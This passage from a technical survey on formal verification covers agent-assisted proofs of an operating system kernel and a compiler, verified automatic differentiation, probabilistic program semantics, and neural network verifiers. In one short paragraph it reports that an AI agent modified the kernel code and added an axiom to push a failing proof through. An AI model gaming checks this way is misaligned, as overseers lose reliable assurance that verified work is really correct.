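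The comparison with seL4 is rough. The seL4 team proved that a C program implements an abstract specification, and later extended the result to the binary. They assumed the behavior of address translation and left out multiple cores and direct memory access by devices. The xv6 proof covers all three, but it builds on the Sail model and on Iris, a mature separation logic for Rocq, neither of which existed when the seL4 project began.

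A compiler proof allows a closer comparison, because people and AI used the same method on neighbouring passes of CertiCoq. Experts had spent several months on a 5,294-line proof for one pass. In about 96 hours, Claude adapted it into a 7,783-line proof for the pass that names intermediate results. Paraskevopoulou corrected two steps by hand and didn't record how long she spent supervising. Claude had earlier tried to finish an abandoned partial proof and stalled, then succeeded after starting again with the human proof as a template.

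Tu and colleagues' agent, AutoRocq, proved 30.9% of lemmas from verifying C programs and 48.0% of lemmas from mathematics. Lemmas about programs tend to include many assumptions about integer ranges and possible paths through the code. In one successful proof, 48 of the agent's 59 attempted steps failed, but it still finished in under three minutes.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) report a much higher rate than AutoRocq's. Their system, Aria, gives a general coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 strict rules about when a proof counts as finished. It proved all 318 lemmas in reglang, a Coq library about regular languages, where earlier provers based on language models had proved barely one in eight. AutoRocq worked on different lemmas, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure progress. But general coding agents have become hard to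 beat. *RAIN* (2026), which describes an agent built specially for Rocq, claims lower costs than strong coding agents but only competitive results.

Agents have also changed how proofs are maintained. A small edit to xv6 can shift the addresses of most functions in the binary and break every proof that mentions those addresses. No team would want to repair these proofs by hand after each compilation. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved to a new version of the source code 26 times, and the median update took an agent 35 minutes and two human prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours because a new check in the C code changed a specification. After the Rocq proof was complete, an agent translated the whole development to Lean with far less supervision than the original needed.

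### What people supplied

The two researchers wrote 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words in all. Most were short requests to prove a particular function. In the longer ones, the researchers decided which concepts the proofs should use, which was the task the agents did worst.

Without guidance, for example, the agents specified each file system function by its effect on individual disk blocks. They then had to prove, for every system call, what would happen if the power failed between two block writes. The specifications grew until the agents could no longer finish the proofs. The researchers made them introduce files and directories as abstract objects, and prove once that the file system's log applies each group of writes completely or not at all. After that, the agents completed the work.

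Agents that were struggling rarely stopped on their own. They kept adding lemmas for days, and the researchers discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. In the hardest cases, they did this three times. One agent couldn't prove a function correct because the kernel had a bug. It didn't recognise the bug, so it changed the kernel code and added an axiom to get past the problem.

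Intermediate specifications need less scrutiny than one might expect, because the top-level proof fails if they don't fit together, but the top-level statement has no such check. Late in the project, the researchers asked an agent to archive the documents for completed tasks, and it replied that crash safety wasn't finished. The existing theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it didn't guarantee that files would survive a crash. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read to the end.

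Agents are also starting to do some of the design work. While adapting the kernel's disk cache to the weaker memory model, one agent spent two days revising a plan that kept failing. The researchers had two other agents review the plan. The three exchanged about ten revisions in a few hours, and the first agent then finished the proofs in about two hours.

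## Proofs about differentiation and probability in machine-learning programs

The xv6 proof deals with execution because no simple mathematical function describes what an operating system kernel does. Derivatives and probability distributions already have mathematical definitions, so a specification can refer to them directly. Machine learning requires both. Training a neural network means repeatedly computing the derivative of an error measure with respect to the network's parameters, and many models and training methods draw random numbers.

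### Differentiation with dual numbers

Automatic differentiation transforms a program by applying the chain rule to each operation. In the simplest version, forward mode, every number becomes a dual number, a pair of a value and a derivative. Huot, Staton and Vákár (2020), in *Correctness of Automatic Differentiation via Diffeologies and Categorical Gluing*, define the transformation for a small typed functional language. These are the main rules, where D(t) has the value (a, a′) and D(s) has the value (b, b′):

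```
D(x)      = x                           x now stands for a pair
D(c)      = (c, 0)                      for a constant c
D(t + s)  = (a + b, a′ + b′)
D(t · s)  = (a · b, a · b′ + a′ · b)
D(λx. t)  = λx. D(t)
D(t s)    = D(t) D(s)                   function application
```

Take the program

```
let sq = λy. y · y in sq(sq(x)) + 5 · x
```

which computes x⁴ + 5x. To differentiate it at x = 3, we start with the pair (3, 1), because the derivative of x with respect to itself is 1:

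```
sq(3, 1)            = (9, 3 · 1 + 1 · 3)   = (9, 6)
sq(9, 6)            = (81, 9 · 6 + 6 · 9)  = (81, 108)
(5, 0) · (3, 1)     = (15, 5 · 1 + 0 · 3)  = (15, 5)
(81, 108) + (15, 5) = (96, 113)
```

The derivative from calculus, 4x³ + 5, is also 113 at x = 3. The transformation converted sq once and used the result twice, without expanding the program into a polynomial.

If a program has several inputs, we give one of them the derivative 1 and the others 0 in each run, so a network with a million parameters would need a million runs. Training therefore uses reverse mode, which runs the program once and then passes derivatives backwards from the output to all the inputs.

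### Why the transformed program denotes the derivative

For a program t with one real input and a real result, the correctness theorem is

```
⟦D(t)⟧(x, 1) = (⟦t⟧(x), ⟦t⟧′(x))
```

If the language had only numbers, we could prove this by induction on t. With functions such as sq, the induction gets stuck as it did for adequacy, and Huot and colleagues also use a logical relation. A single value doesn't determine a derivative, so their relation connects curves, which are functions of a real number r:

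```
at real     f is related to the pair (f, f′), for every smooth f
at σ → τ    F is related to G if, whenever f is related to g,
            r ↦ F(r)(f(r)) is related to r ↦ G(r)(g(r))
```

A function is smooth if it can be differentiated any number of times. The main lemma is that if t takes curves as inputs and D(t) takes their related partners, then the two results are related. For a product t · s, the induction hypothesis gives curves f and g with partners (f, f′) and (g, g′). The rule for D gives (f · g, f · g′ + f′ · g). By the product rule, the second component is the derivative of f · g, so the results are related. The application case follows directly from the definition of the relation at function types. The theorem follows by taking as input the curve r ↦ r, whose partner is r ↦ (r, 1).

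The semantics also needs a notion of smoothness for functions that take functions as arguments. Ordinary calculus works on the spaces ℝᵖ, and none of these is large enough to represent the type real → real, because polynomials with d coefficients already form a d-dimensional family of functions for every d. Huot and colleagues use diffeological spaces. Such a space is a set together with a chosen collection of maps into it, called plots, and a function between two spaces is smooth if it turns plots into plots. A higher-order function is then smooth when it turns smooth functions into smooth functions. A program from numbers to numbers is therefore smooth in the ordinary sense, even if it uses higher-order functions internally.

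This language has no recursion. *Logical Relations for Partial Features and Automatic Differentiation Correctness* (2022) extends the method to recursive types and partial functions, for both forward and reverse modes. It notes that the proofs become surprisingly complex once programs may fail to return a result.

Reverse mode has a further difficulty with data that can take several forms. Suppose a value is either a position, with two numbers, or a color, with three. The derivative passed backwards has two or three components, depending on which form occurred during the run, but a simple type system requires one fixed type. Lucatelli Nunes, Simm and Vákár (2026), in *Simply Typed Reverse-Mode Automatic Differentiation with Variants*, put both forms into a common space, which has five components in this example, and add a projection that sets the unused components to zero. They prove that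 exactly one backward function respects these projections and agrees with the true derivative on the components in use.

### Machine-checked differentiation

The proofs above are on paper. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, present Certigrad, a Lean program that trains models containing random steps, as the first machine-learning system developed with machine-checked proofs. The error of such a model is an average over its random choices, and Certigrad estimates the gradient (the list of derivatives for all parameters) by sampling. The main theorem states that the estimates are unbiased:

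```
average of the sampled gradients = gradient of the average error
```

It doesn't limit how far a single estimate may lie from the average.

Certigrad's developers illustrate how proving exposes mistakes with the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer implements its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). After Lean has applied the rules of calculus, it remains to prove

```
1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)
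```

This holds only at x = 0, so the proof fails. The right side is also the code the programmer should have written.

Lean had no suitable calculus library at the time, so Selsam and colleagues assumed the real numbers, an integration operator and the standard rules of differentiation as axioms. They warn that a single missing precondition could make such an axiom false. For speed, Certigrad multiplies matrices with Eigen, a C++ library, so the theorem applies to a real run only if Eigen computes the same functions as the verified definitions, which, like the theorem, use exact real numbers. Certigrad trained a model on images of handwritten digits about as well as TensorFlow did.

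Later proofs cover features that Certigrad left out. In Coq, Paulo Emílio de Vilhena and François Pottier verified a reverse-mode library that records a program's operations while it runs. The library relies on mutable memory and on effect handlers, which let it intercept each arithmetic operation. Their proof uses separation logic, as the xv6 proof does, rather than a denotational semantics.

Since these theorems leave out running time, Tom Smeding and Matthijs Vákár used Agda to prove a theorem about the number of steps a program takes. Their optimised reverse-mode transformation produces programs that take a constant multiple of the original program's steps, which is the order expected of reverse mode. The steps are abstract, so the theorem doesn't predict running times on a particular processor.

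*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) proves in Lean that reverse-mode differentiation computes the derivative of a network's denotation, provided the derivative supplied for each operation is correct.

Instead of verifying the differentiator, one can have it produce a proof with every answer. Shahin (2026), in *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean*, adds a command to Lean that takes a function and returns its derivative, a condition on x, and a proof that the derivative is correct wherever the condition holds. For log(3/x), the result is

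```
derivative   (0 · x − 3 · 1)/x² / (3/x)
condition    x ≠ 0 and 3/x ≠ 0
```

The derivative simplifies to −1/x, but the command leaves that simplification to the user. The search combines theorems from mathlib, and the kernel checks the finished proof, so nobody has to trust the search. Coq, HOL4 and Isabelle already had tools that compute derivatives with proofs, but these leave the user to handle conditions such as x ≠ 0.

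Shahin tested the command on 500 randomly generated functions of one variable. It differentiated all of them, with a median time of 0.18 seconds. The proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms, so mathlib now proves what Certigrad had to assume. One of the 500 theorems is vacuous because no x satisfies its condition. The function contains the factor 84 + (−84), and the condition requires a product with this factor to be nonzero. A simpler example is 1/(x − x). Lean defines division by zero as zero, so this function is 0 everywhere and has the derivative 0, but the command returns the impossible condition x − x ≠ 0. Shahin suggests also proving that at least one x meets the condition, which is the check recommended above for preconditions in general.

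### The corner of ReLU

Many networks use the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). It has no derivative at 0, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. Huot and colleagues' theorem requires smooth operations, so it doesn't cover ReLU. TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used machine-learning libraries, return 0 as the derivative of ReLU at 0. This seems harmless, but it leads to wrong answers even for functions that do have a derivative. The standard example, which Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, credit to Kakade and Lee, is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). It equals x for every x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, however, the transformed program computes

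```
ReLU(0, 1)        = (0, 0)
ReLU(0, −1)       = (0, 0)
(0, 0) − (0, 0)   = (0, 0)
```

and returns the derivative 0.

No other choice for the derivative of ReLU at 0 works for every program. If we choose c, the transformation returns c · 1 − c · (−1) = 2c for this program, which is correct only if c = 1/2. The program ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(x) is 0 for every x, so its derivative is 0, but at x = 0 the transformation returns c² − c, which is correct only if c = 0 or c = 1.

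The example also shows a limit on what equal denotations guarantee. The programs x and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) denote the same function, so by compositionality a compiler may replace one with the other inside a larger program. But differentiation transforms them into programs that denote different functions, so making the replacement before differentiation can change the computed gradient.

### Correct almost everywhere

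In these examples the transformation fails only at isolated points, so one can weaken the theorem. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) discusses a definition under which a system is correct if, for every program whose function is differentiable almost everywhere, it returns the derivative at almost every input. "Almost every" allows exceptions on a set of measure zero, which on the real line means a set that intervals of arbitrarily small total length can cover, such as any finite or countable set.

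It is tempting to argue that corners are rare, so the chain rule must hold almost everywhere. But consider

```
f(x) = 1/2        g(y) = ReLU(y − 1/2) + 1/2
```

The function g has a single corner, at y = 1/2, and f sends every input there. The chain rule for g(f(x)) needs the derivative of g at 1/2, so the rule fails for every x, even though g(f(x)) is constant. Lee and colleagues also construct two continuous functions that have derivatives almost everywhere, but whose composition has no derivative on a set of measure 1/2.

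They therefore require more of the basic operations. The input space must split into finitely or countably many pieces, with boundaries described by analytic functions (functions that equal their own Taylor series near each point), and on each piece the operation must agree with an analytic function. They call such functions PAP. ReLU qualifies, with the function 0 on x ≤ 0 and the function x on x > 0. Differentiating each piece separately gives an "intensional derivative", which depends on how we choose the pieces. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the pieces of the two calls combine like this:

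| Piece | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on the piece | Derivative of that formula |
|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | 0 − (−x) = x | 1 |
| x = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| x > 0 | x − 0 = x | 1 |

At the single point x = 0, the functions x and 0 have the same value but different slopes, which explains the wrong answer.

Unlike ordinary derivatives, intensional derivatives of PAP functions exist everywhere and always obey the chain rule. It follows by induction on programs that a system that uses an intensional derivative for every basic operation computes an intensional derivative of the whole program, which agrees with the ordinary derivative almost everywhere. The proof covers a language with conditionals but without loops.

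Existing systems don't always meet the condition on basic operations. When Lee and colleagues wrote their paper, TensorFlow and PyTorch returned infinity as the derivative of the square root at 0. The program √(x · 0) is 0 for every x, so its derivative should be 0 too. But when both systems applied the chain rule, they multiplied 0 by infinity and returned NaN ("not a number") as the derivative everywhere.

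### Derivatives at the numbers a machine can store

A computer can store only finitely many numbers, and a finite set has measure zero. The theorem therefore allows a wrong derivative at every input that a program will ever receive. The 2023 paper by Lee and colleagues includes a family of programs for which this happens. We can see how they work on an imaginary machine that stores only the numbers 0 and 1. Let g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is another way to write x, and let

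```
p(x) = g(x) + g(x − 1) − x
```

Then p(x) = x − 1, so the derivative is 1. At x = 0, the first g contributes 0 instead of 1, so the transformation returns 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. At x = 1, the second g contributes 0 instead of 1, and the transformation again returns 0.

This counterexample is contrived, and Lee and colleagues show that a large class of networks can't contain one like it. Suppose every neuron has its own bias, a parameter that the network adds to the neuron's input before applying ReLU. Then automatic differentiation returns the correct derivative with respect to the network's parameters wherever that derivative exists. With biases, the counterexample becomes ReLU(w + b₁) − ReLU(−w + b₂). If all three parameters are 0 and we change only b₁, the result changes like ReLU(b₁), which has a corner at 0, so the network has no derivative there for the system to get wrong. At such points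 the system still returns a generalised derivative, one obtained from derivatives at nearby points, provided that it treats corners in the usual way.

The paper also bounds how often a network has no derivative at all. As a share of all settings of the parameters, this happens in at most

```
number of corners in the activation functions / number of storable values
```

For a million ReLU neurons and 32-bit numbers, the bound is about 0.02%. With 16-bit numbers there are only 65,536 values, so the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The result on biases usually doesn't cover convolutional layers, because several of their outputs share one bias. For these layers, the paper bounds the share of parameter settings that give wrong derivatives but can't rule out such settings. The analysis restricts parameters to numbers a machine can store but assumes exact arithmetic on them, so rounding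 during computation can add further errors.

### Programs that denote measures

A program that draws random numbers can return different results for the same input. Its denotation is a kernel, which takes an input x and a set A of possible results and returns the weight of A. If the program only draws samples, this weight is the probability that the result lies in A. To run t and then u on its result y, we average over y:

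```
⟦let y = t in u⟧(x, A) = ∫ ⟦u⟧(x, y, A) ⟦t⟧(x, dy)
```

When t has finitely many possible results, the integral is a weighted sum.

Probabilistic programming languages also have a command that multiplies the weight of the current run by a number, which lets a program take account of data. Suppose a program picks a fair coin or a two-headed coin with probability 1/2 each, and we then observe heads. The run with the fair coin gets weight 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, and the run with the two-headed coin gets 1/2 · 1 = 1/2. Dividing by the total, 3/4, gives the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3.

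Since a program can multiply by any non-negative number, the total weight may also be infinite, and then some familiar equations can fail. A compiler might want to exchange two independent steps:

```
let x = t in let y = u in v   =   let y = u in let x = t in v
```

This exchanges two integrals, which isn't valid for all measures. On the interval from 0 to 1, let t measure sets by their length and u by their number of points, and let v have weight 1 if x = y and 0 otherwise. Integrating over x first gives 0 for every y, because a single point has no length, so the total is 0. Integrating over y first gives 1 for every x, because exactly one y matches, so the total is 1.

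Sam Staton solved this by using only s-finite kernels, which are countable sums of kernels with bounded total weight. For these the exchange is always valid, and sequencing two of them gives another s-finite kernel. The measure that counts the points of an interval is not s-finite, so no program in his language can denote it. Affeldt, Cohen and Saito formalised s-finite kernels in Coq in *Semantics of Probabilistic Programs using s-Finite Kernels in Coq* (2023). They built on MathComp-Analysis, a library that assumes classical logic and already contained measures and integrals. With their definitions, a user can prove in Coq that a transformation of a probabilistic program preserves the program's meaning.

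Higher-order functions also cause trouble for probability. A measure can't sensibly assign a weight to every set of real numbers, so measure theory uses only certain "measurable" sets and the functions compatible with them, called measurable functions. Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that no choice of measurable sets on the space of all measurable functions from the reals to the reals makes function application, which takes f and x to f(x), measurable. Quasi-Borel spaces, introduced by Heunen, Kammar, Staton and Yang in 2017, avoid this problem much as diffeological spaces do for smoothness. Both equip a set with a chosen collection of maps into it. In a quasi-Borel space, these maps come from the real line and take the place of a collection of measurable subsets.

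### Verified samplers

A sampler that returns whole numbers needs much less theory. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros et al., 2025) describes SampCert, a Lean library that represents such a sampler as a function that assigns a weight to each result. SampCert's samplers produce noise for differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics that reveal little about any one person. Amazon Web Services uses these samplers in its privacy products.

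A loop denotes the limit of versions that stop after n rounds, as with a step budget. Suppose a program needs one of the numbers 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability but can obtain only random bits. It can read two bits as a number from 0 to 3 and try again whenever it gets 3. The weights are then

| Rounds allowed | Weight of each of 0, 1 and 2 | Probability of no result yet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
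| 2 | 5/16 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 21/64 | 1/64 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 0 |

The program could draw 3 forever, but only with probability 0. SampCert proves that its samplers have exactly the discrete Laplace and Gaussian distributions, and that adding their noise satisfies the definition of privacy. Exactness matters because rounding in ordinary floating-point samplers can reveal the private value that the noise should hide, as Ilya Mironov showed in 2012. The proof assumes that the random bits are fair and independent. SampCert's weights also don't record how long a run takes, so the theorem doesn't rule out a leak through timing.

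Other samplers only approach the intended distribution. A Boltzmann machine is a network whose neurons switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the other neurons. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk, 2025) proves in Lean that repeated updates converge to a unique distribution from any starting state. The theorem describes the limit, but a real program stops after finitely many updates. Most of the paper's definitions for Boltzmann machines also use mathlib's real numbers and can't run, so the theorem isn't about an executable sampler.

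The same project covers Hopfield networks, an older kind whose neurons update without randomness. The formalisation showed that textbook statements of their convergence leave out a fairness condition on the order of updates. Without this condition, updates could skip a neuron forever, and the network might never reach a stable state.

### From a correct gradient to a trained network

Training can fail even when the gradient is exact. Suppose we minimise x² by repeatedly subtracting 1.1 times the derivative, 2x. Each step replaces x by x − 2.2x = −1.2x. Starting from x = 1, we get −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.728, moving further from the minimum at 0 each time. A small enough step size would fix this, but proving that the derivative is correct doesn't establish which step size to use.

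Selsam and colleagues list other reasons why training goes wrong in a program without bugs, including noisy data, an unsuitable model and numerical instability. Training can also succeed at the wrong task. If someone has labelled all the wolves in the training photographs as dogs, an exact gradient helps the network learn to label wolves as dogs. Theorems about differentiation and sampling hold for every network and every data set, so they can't show whether a particular network learned the right labels. To guarantee how a trained network behaves, one has to prove something about its learned parameters.

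## Proving properties of a trained network

A trained network is a program with a simple meaning. In a basic network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned numbers, adds more learned numbers and applies a fixed function such as ReLU. The network denotes the composition of its layers. It has no loops, so its semantics needs neither ⊥ nor fixed points.

Proofs about a trained network are also hard because training doesn't produce facts that a proof can be based on. The factorial loop has such a fact, which is that the value of X! · Y stays constant, and anyone who understands the loop can use it. Training produces only a million numbers, so researchers rely mostly on automatic tools, called neural network verifiers, that calculate with the numbers directly.

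### What one can state about a network

Let N be the function that a network denotes. These are common specifications:

```
Output bounds    if x lies in the set X, then a ≤ N(x) ≤ b
Robustness       if every entry of x′ is within ε of the same entry of x₀,
                 then N assigns x′ and x₀ to the same class
Monotonicity     if x ≤ x′, then N(x) ≤ N(x′)
Control          a machine steered by N never enters an unsafe state
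```

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes practical examples. One network predicts how long an aircraft part will last, and verifiers have to prove bounds, robustness and monotonicity for it. Another steers a drone, and verifiers have to prove that the drone settles into a stable state.

A robustness theorem can show that a network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly, but not that the answer is correct. If a network calls a photograph of a wolf a dog, the theorem can show that it also calls every slightly altered copy a dog.

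For a driverless car, we would like to prove that the network's output N(x) is "pedestrian" for every image x that shows a pedestrian. The requirement on the output is easy to write as a formula, but the condition that x shows a pedestrian is not. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and nobody knows a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian, which is why people train networks for this task.

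One substitute is to prove robustness around photographs that people have labelled, but such theorems cover only images almost identical to those photographs. Another is to generate the images with a second network. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generator network takes a distance and four other numbers and draws a road with a vehicle at that distance. Another network then estimates the distance from the picture. Together they form a single network with five inputs, and the specification requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. This replaces "a picture of a vehicle 10 metres away" with "a picture that the generator draws for the distance 10". The theorem doesn't establish that the generator draws such pictures correctly, or that it can draw everything a camera might record.

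### Pushing intervals through a network

A set such as "all x between 0 and 2" has too many members to test one by one. Interval propagation instead computes, for each operation in the network, an interval that contains all its possible results. Two of the rules are

```
[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
ReLU([a, b])    = [max(a, 0), max(b, 0)]
```

Consider this small network with one input:

```
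y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)        for 0 ≤ x ≤ 2
```

Up to x = 1, the second term is 0 and y equals x. From there on, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range of y is therefore [0, 1]. Interval propagation gives

```
ReLU(x)      in [0, 2]
x − 1        in [−1, 1]
ReLU(x − 1)  in [0, 1]
y            in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]
```

The method is sound, meaning the computed interval always contains every possible output. Each rule has this property for its own operation, and induction over the operations extends it to the whole network. The method is also incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove a true statement. Here y ≥ 0 is true, but the computed interval includes −1. For y to be −1, the first term would have to be 0, as it is at x = 0, and the second 1, as it is at x = 2. The subtraction rule allows this combination because it treats the terms as independent, although both depend on the same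 x.

Splitting the input range at 1 helps:

| Piece | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] |
| 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | [1, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |

Both intervals for y start at 0, so this proves y ≥ 0, but the upper bound is still 2. On a piece that lies between 1 and 2 and has width w, the rules give the interval [1 − w, 1 + w] for y. Using pieces of width 0.1 proves y ≤ 1.1, but no finite number of pieces proves y ≤ 1.

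### Linear bounds and the cost of splitting

Better verifiers bound each ReLU by straight lines, which preserve the connection with x. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies below the line (z + 1)/2 and above the line αz, for any α from 0 to 1. In the example, z is x − 1, and ReLU(x) is x because x is never negative. This gives

```
y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0
y ≤ x − α · (x − 1)
```

With α = 1, the second line becomes y ≤ 1, so a single pass without splitting proves the exact range. With α = 0, the pass proves only y ≤ 2. A large network has many such slopes, and a verifier has to search for good values. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, searches by gradient ascent.

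Linear bounds also lose precision in deeper networks, so verifiers have to split the problem into cases. They can split the input range or split on a ReLU, which is linear once we know whether its input z is above or below zero. With 50 undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵. Halving the range of every input produces 32 pieces for a network with five inputs, but for a small color photograph with 3,072 values, the number of pieces has 925 digits.

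Verifiers avoid most of this work by splitting only where the bounds are too loose, but any such strategy will probably still take exponential time on some networks. If p and q can only be 0 or 1, then ReLU(p + q − 1) is 1 exactly when both are 1, and 1 − p swaps 0 and 1. A network can therefore compute "and" and "not", and so any logical formula. Proving that such a network never outputs 1 means proving that no assignment makes the formula true, and every known algorithm for that problem takes exponential time on some formulas.

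### Checking the verifier's answer

A verifier is a large program, often running on a graphics processor, and can have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance. If two verifiers give different answers, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that violates the specification, and the organisers run the network on it. A verifier that wrongly reports a proof can therefore score points if no competitor finds a counterexample.

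The 2026 entrants show why this matters. SobolBox, which finished twelfth, sometimes reports a property as proved because a search found no violation, and its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". The runner-up, vibecheck, took two months to build with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and nobody has proved it correct.

As with Shahin's derivatives in Lean, users don't have to trust the search if it also produces a certificate. For the example above, a certificate for y ≤ 1 could consist of the interval [−1, 1] for x − 1 and the slope α = 1. A checker confirms that x − 1 stays in the interval, that the slope is between 0 and 1, and that the resulting upper bound is 1. If the verifier split the problem, the certificate must also show that the pieces cover every case, which can make it very long.

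The checker needs a formal definition of what the network computes. George and colleagues provide one in TorchLean, their Lean library. A network is a graph G whose nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication and ReLU, and its denotation ⟦G⟧ evaluates the nodes in order. The same graph can be evaluated on real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers, intervals or linear bounds. For a specification Φ and a certificate C, the aim is a theorem of this form:

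```
if check(G, Φ, C) = true, then Φ(⟦G⟧)
```

George and colleagues proved that interval propagation is sound, but for linear bounds they promise proved rules only "where available". TorchLean accepts certificates that contain intervals, linear bounds, slopes and the sides chosen for undecided ReLUs, but reproducing all of α,β-CROWN's search in Lean is still in progress.

TorchLean was tested on 30 verification problems for a network that reads handwritten digits. Interval propagation in Lean solved none of them, and linear bounds in Lean solved six. A stronger search outside Lean reported 13 as safe, but these would count as TorchLean results only after Lean replayed their certificates.

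Even the six depend on more than Lean's kernel. For speed, the Lean program calculated the bounds with the processor's floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel can't check. A Python script also translated the network and the specification into a format that TorchLean reads. An error in either step could produce a wrong result even if the soundness proof is correct.

A simpler experiment used a classifier with a single linear layer on 8-by-8-pixel images. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 as robust when each pixel could change by 0.02. Each check took 0.03 milliseconds on average.

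### A language for specifications

A verifier can also work correctly but check a different property from the one intended. It normally reads the network from an ONNX file and the specification from a file in the VNN-LIB language. The first version of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar or semantics, and verifiers came to accept incompatible variants. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version with a grammar, a type system and a denotational semantics.

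A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. Apart from a line with the version number, the question whether y ≥ 0 holds in the example looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))
(assert (< Y[0] 0.0))
```

The file denotes a function that takes a network and returns true if some input satisfies all three assertions. If no input does, the property holds. The meaning of each assertion is built from the meanings of its parts, as in the semantics of IMP.

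Monotonicity compares two runs of one network, but the old version allowed only one network with one input and one output. Users had to merge two copies into a new ONNX file, so the verifier checked a different file from the one they deployed. In the new version, a file can declare f and a copy marked as equal to f, then require X ≤ X′ and Y > Y′. Because the copies are marked as equal, the verifier can reuse bounds from one for the other.

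The meaning of a VNN-LIB file depends on that of the ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but had not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", which lists everything a network format must supply, including its number types and a function that assigns a denotation to each network. When ONNX changes, only the network theory has to change.

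An Agda formalisation of the whole standard rules out many inconsistencies between its grammar, types and semantics. It also provides a definition to use in proving that a verifier follows the standard, or that the software running ONNX files computes a particular function, but it doesn't prove either of these itself.

The standard is already in use. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. The verifiers could read most of these files and fell back on the old version when a file contained a construct they did not support.

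### From a network to the machine it controls

A bound on a controller's output is useful mainly as a step towards a theorem about the car or medical device that it controls. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide the work between a verifier and a proof assistant. If Φ is the safety property of the whole system, they look for a property ψ of the network such that

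```
ψ(N)                                                       verifier
for every f, if ψ(f), then Φ(the system controlled by f)   proof assistant
```

Their running example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. Let p be the car's position across the road, v its sideways velocity and w the wind speed. The sensor reading s differs from p by an error e of at most 0.25, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. The network receives the new and the previous reading and returns a change in velocity. With a dash for the values one step later, the model is

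```
p′ = p + v + w′
v′ = v + N(s′, s)
```

The property ψ for the verifier is

```
if |s′| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25, then |N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25
```

Suppose the road extends 3 units to each side of its middle, and the car was on it at the last two steps. Both readings are then within 3.25, so ψ applies, and N(s′, s) = −2s′ + s + d for some d with |d| < 1.25. Since v + w′ = p′ − p, we get

```
p′ + v′ + w′ = p′ + (p′ − p) + N(s′, s)
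             = 2p′ − p − 2(p′ + e′) + (p + e) + d
             = −2e′ + e + d
```

The size of this sum is less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 2. The next wind speed differs from w′ by at most 1, so the next position, which is p′ + v′ plus that wind speed, is still less than 3 units from the middle. By induction, a car that starts in the middle, at rest and without wind, never leaves the road. Automatic tools that compute the reachable states of a controlled system step by step rarely get beyond a few hundred steps.

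Users write ψ once, in a small language called Vehicle. Vehicle can turn ψ into a training objective for the network, queries for the verifier Marabou and a statement for a proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues proved the theorem about the car in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and the commercial system Imandra.

None of the four proof assistants checks ψ(N) itself. In Rocq and Imandra, ψ(N) is an axiom about a function whose definition is hidden. In Isabelle/HOL, it is an assumption of the part of the development that contains the proof. In Agda, a macro queries Vehicle to check whether Marabou has verified ψ(N). Vehicle keeps a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint that changes when the file changes, so the Agda and Rocq versions can detect that someone has replaced the network. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions don't have this protection yet.

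The trusted base of the car theorem therefore includes Marabou and Vehicle's translation, whose correctness has only a short proof on paper. Daggitt and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable for now because earlier attempts to put trained networks into proof assistants scaled poorly and supported only three kinds of operation. They expect that verifiers will eventually export proofs, which would let an Isabelle/HOL user replace the assumption with a checked theorem.

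Their other case study is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses the next dose from the drug concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The Rocq theorem states that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit. Here ψ requires the present concentration plus the peak caused by the new dose to stay within the limit. The drug left from earlier doses only decays from then on, so the true total can't exceed this sum.

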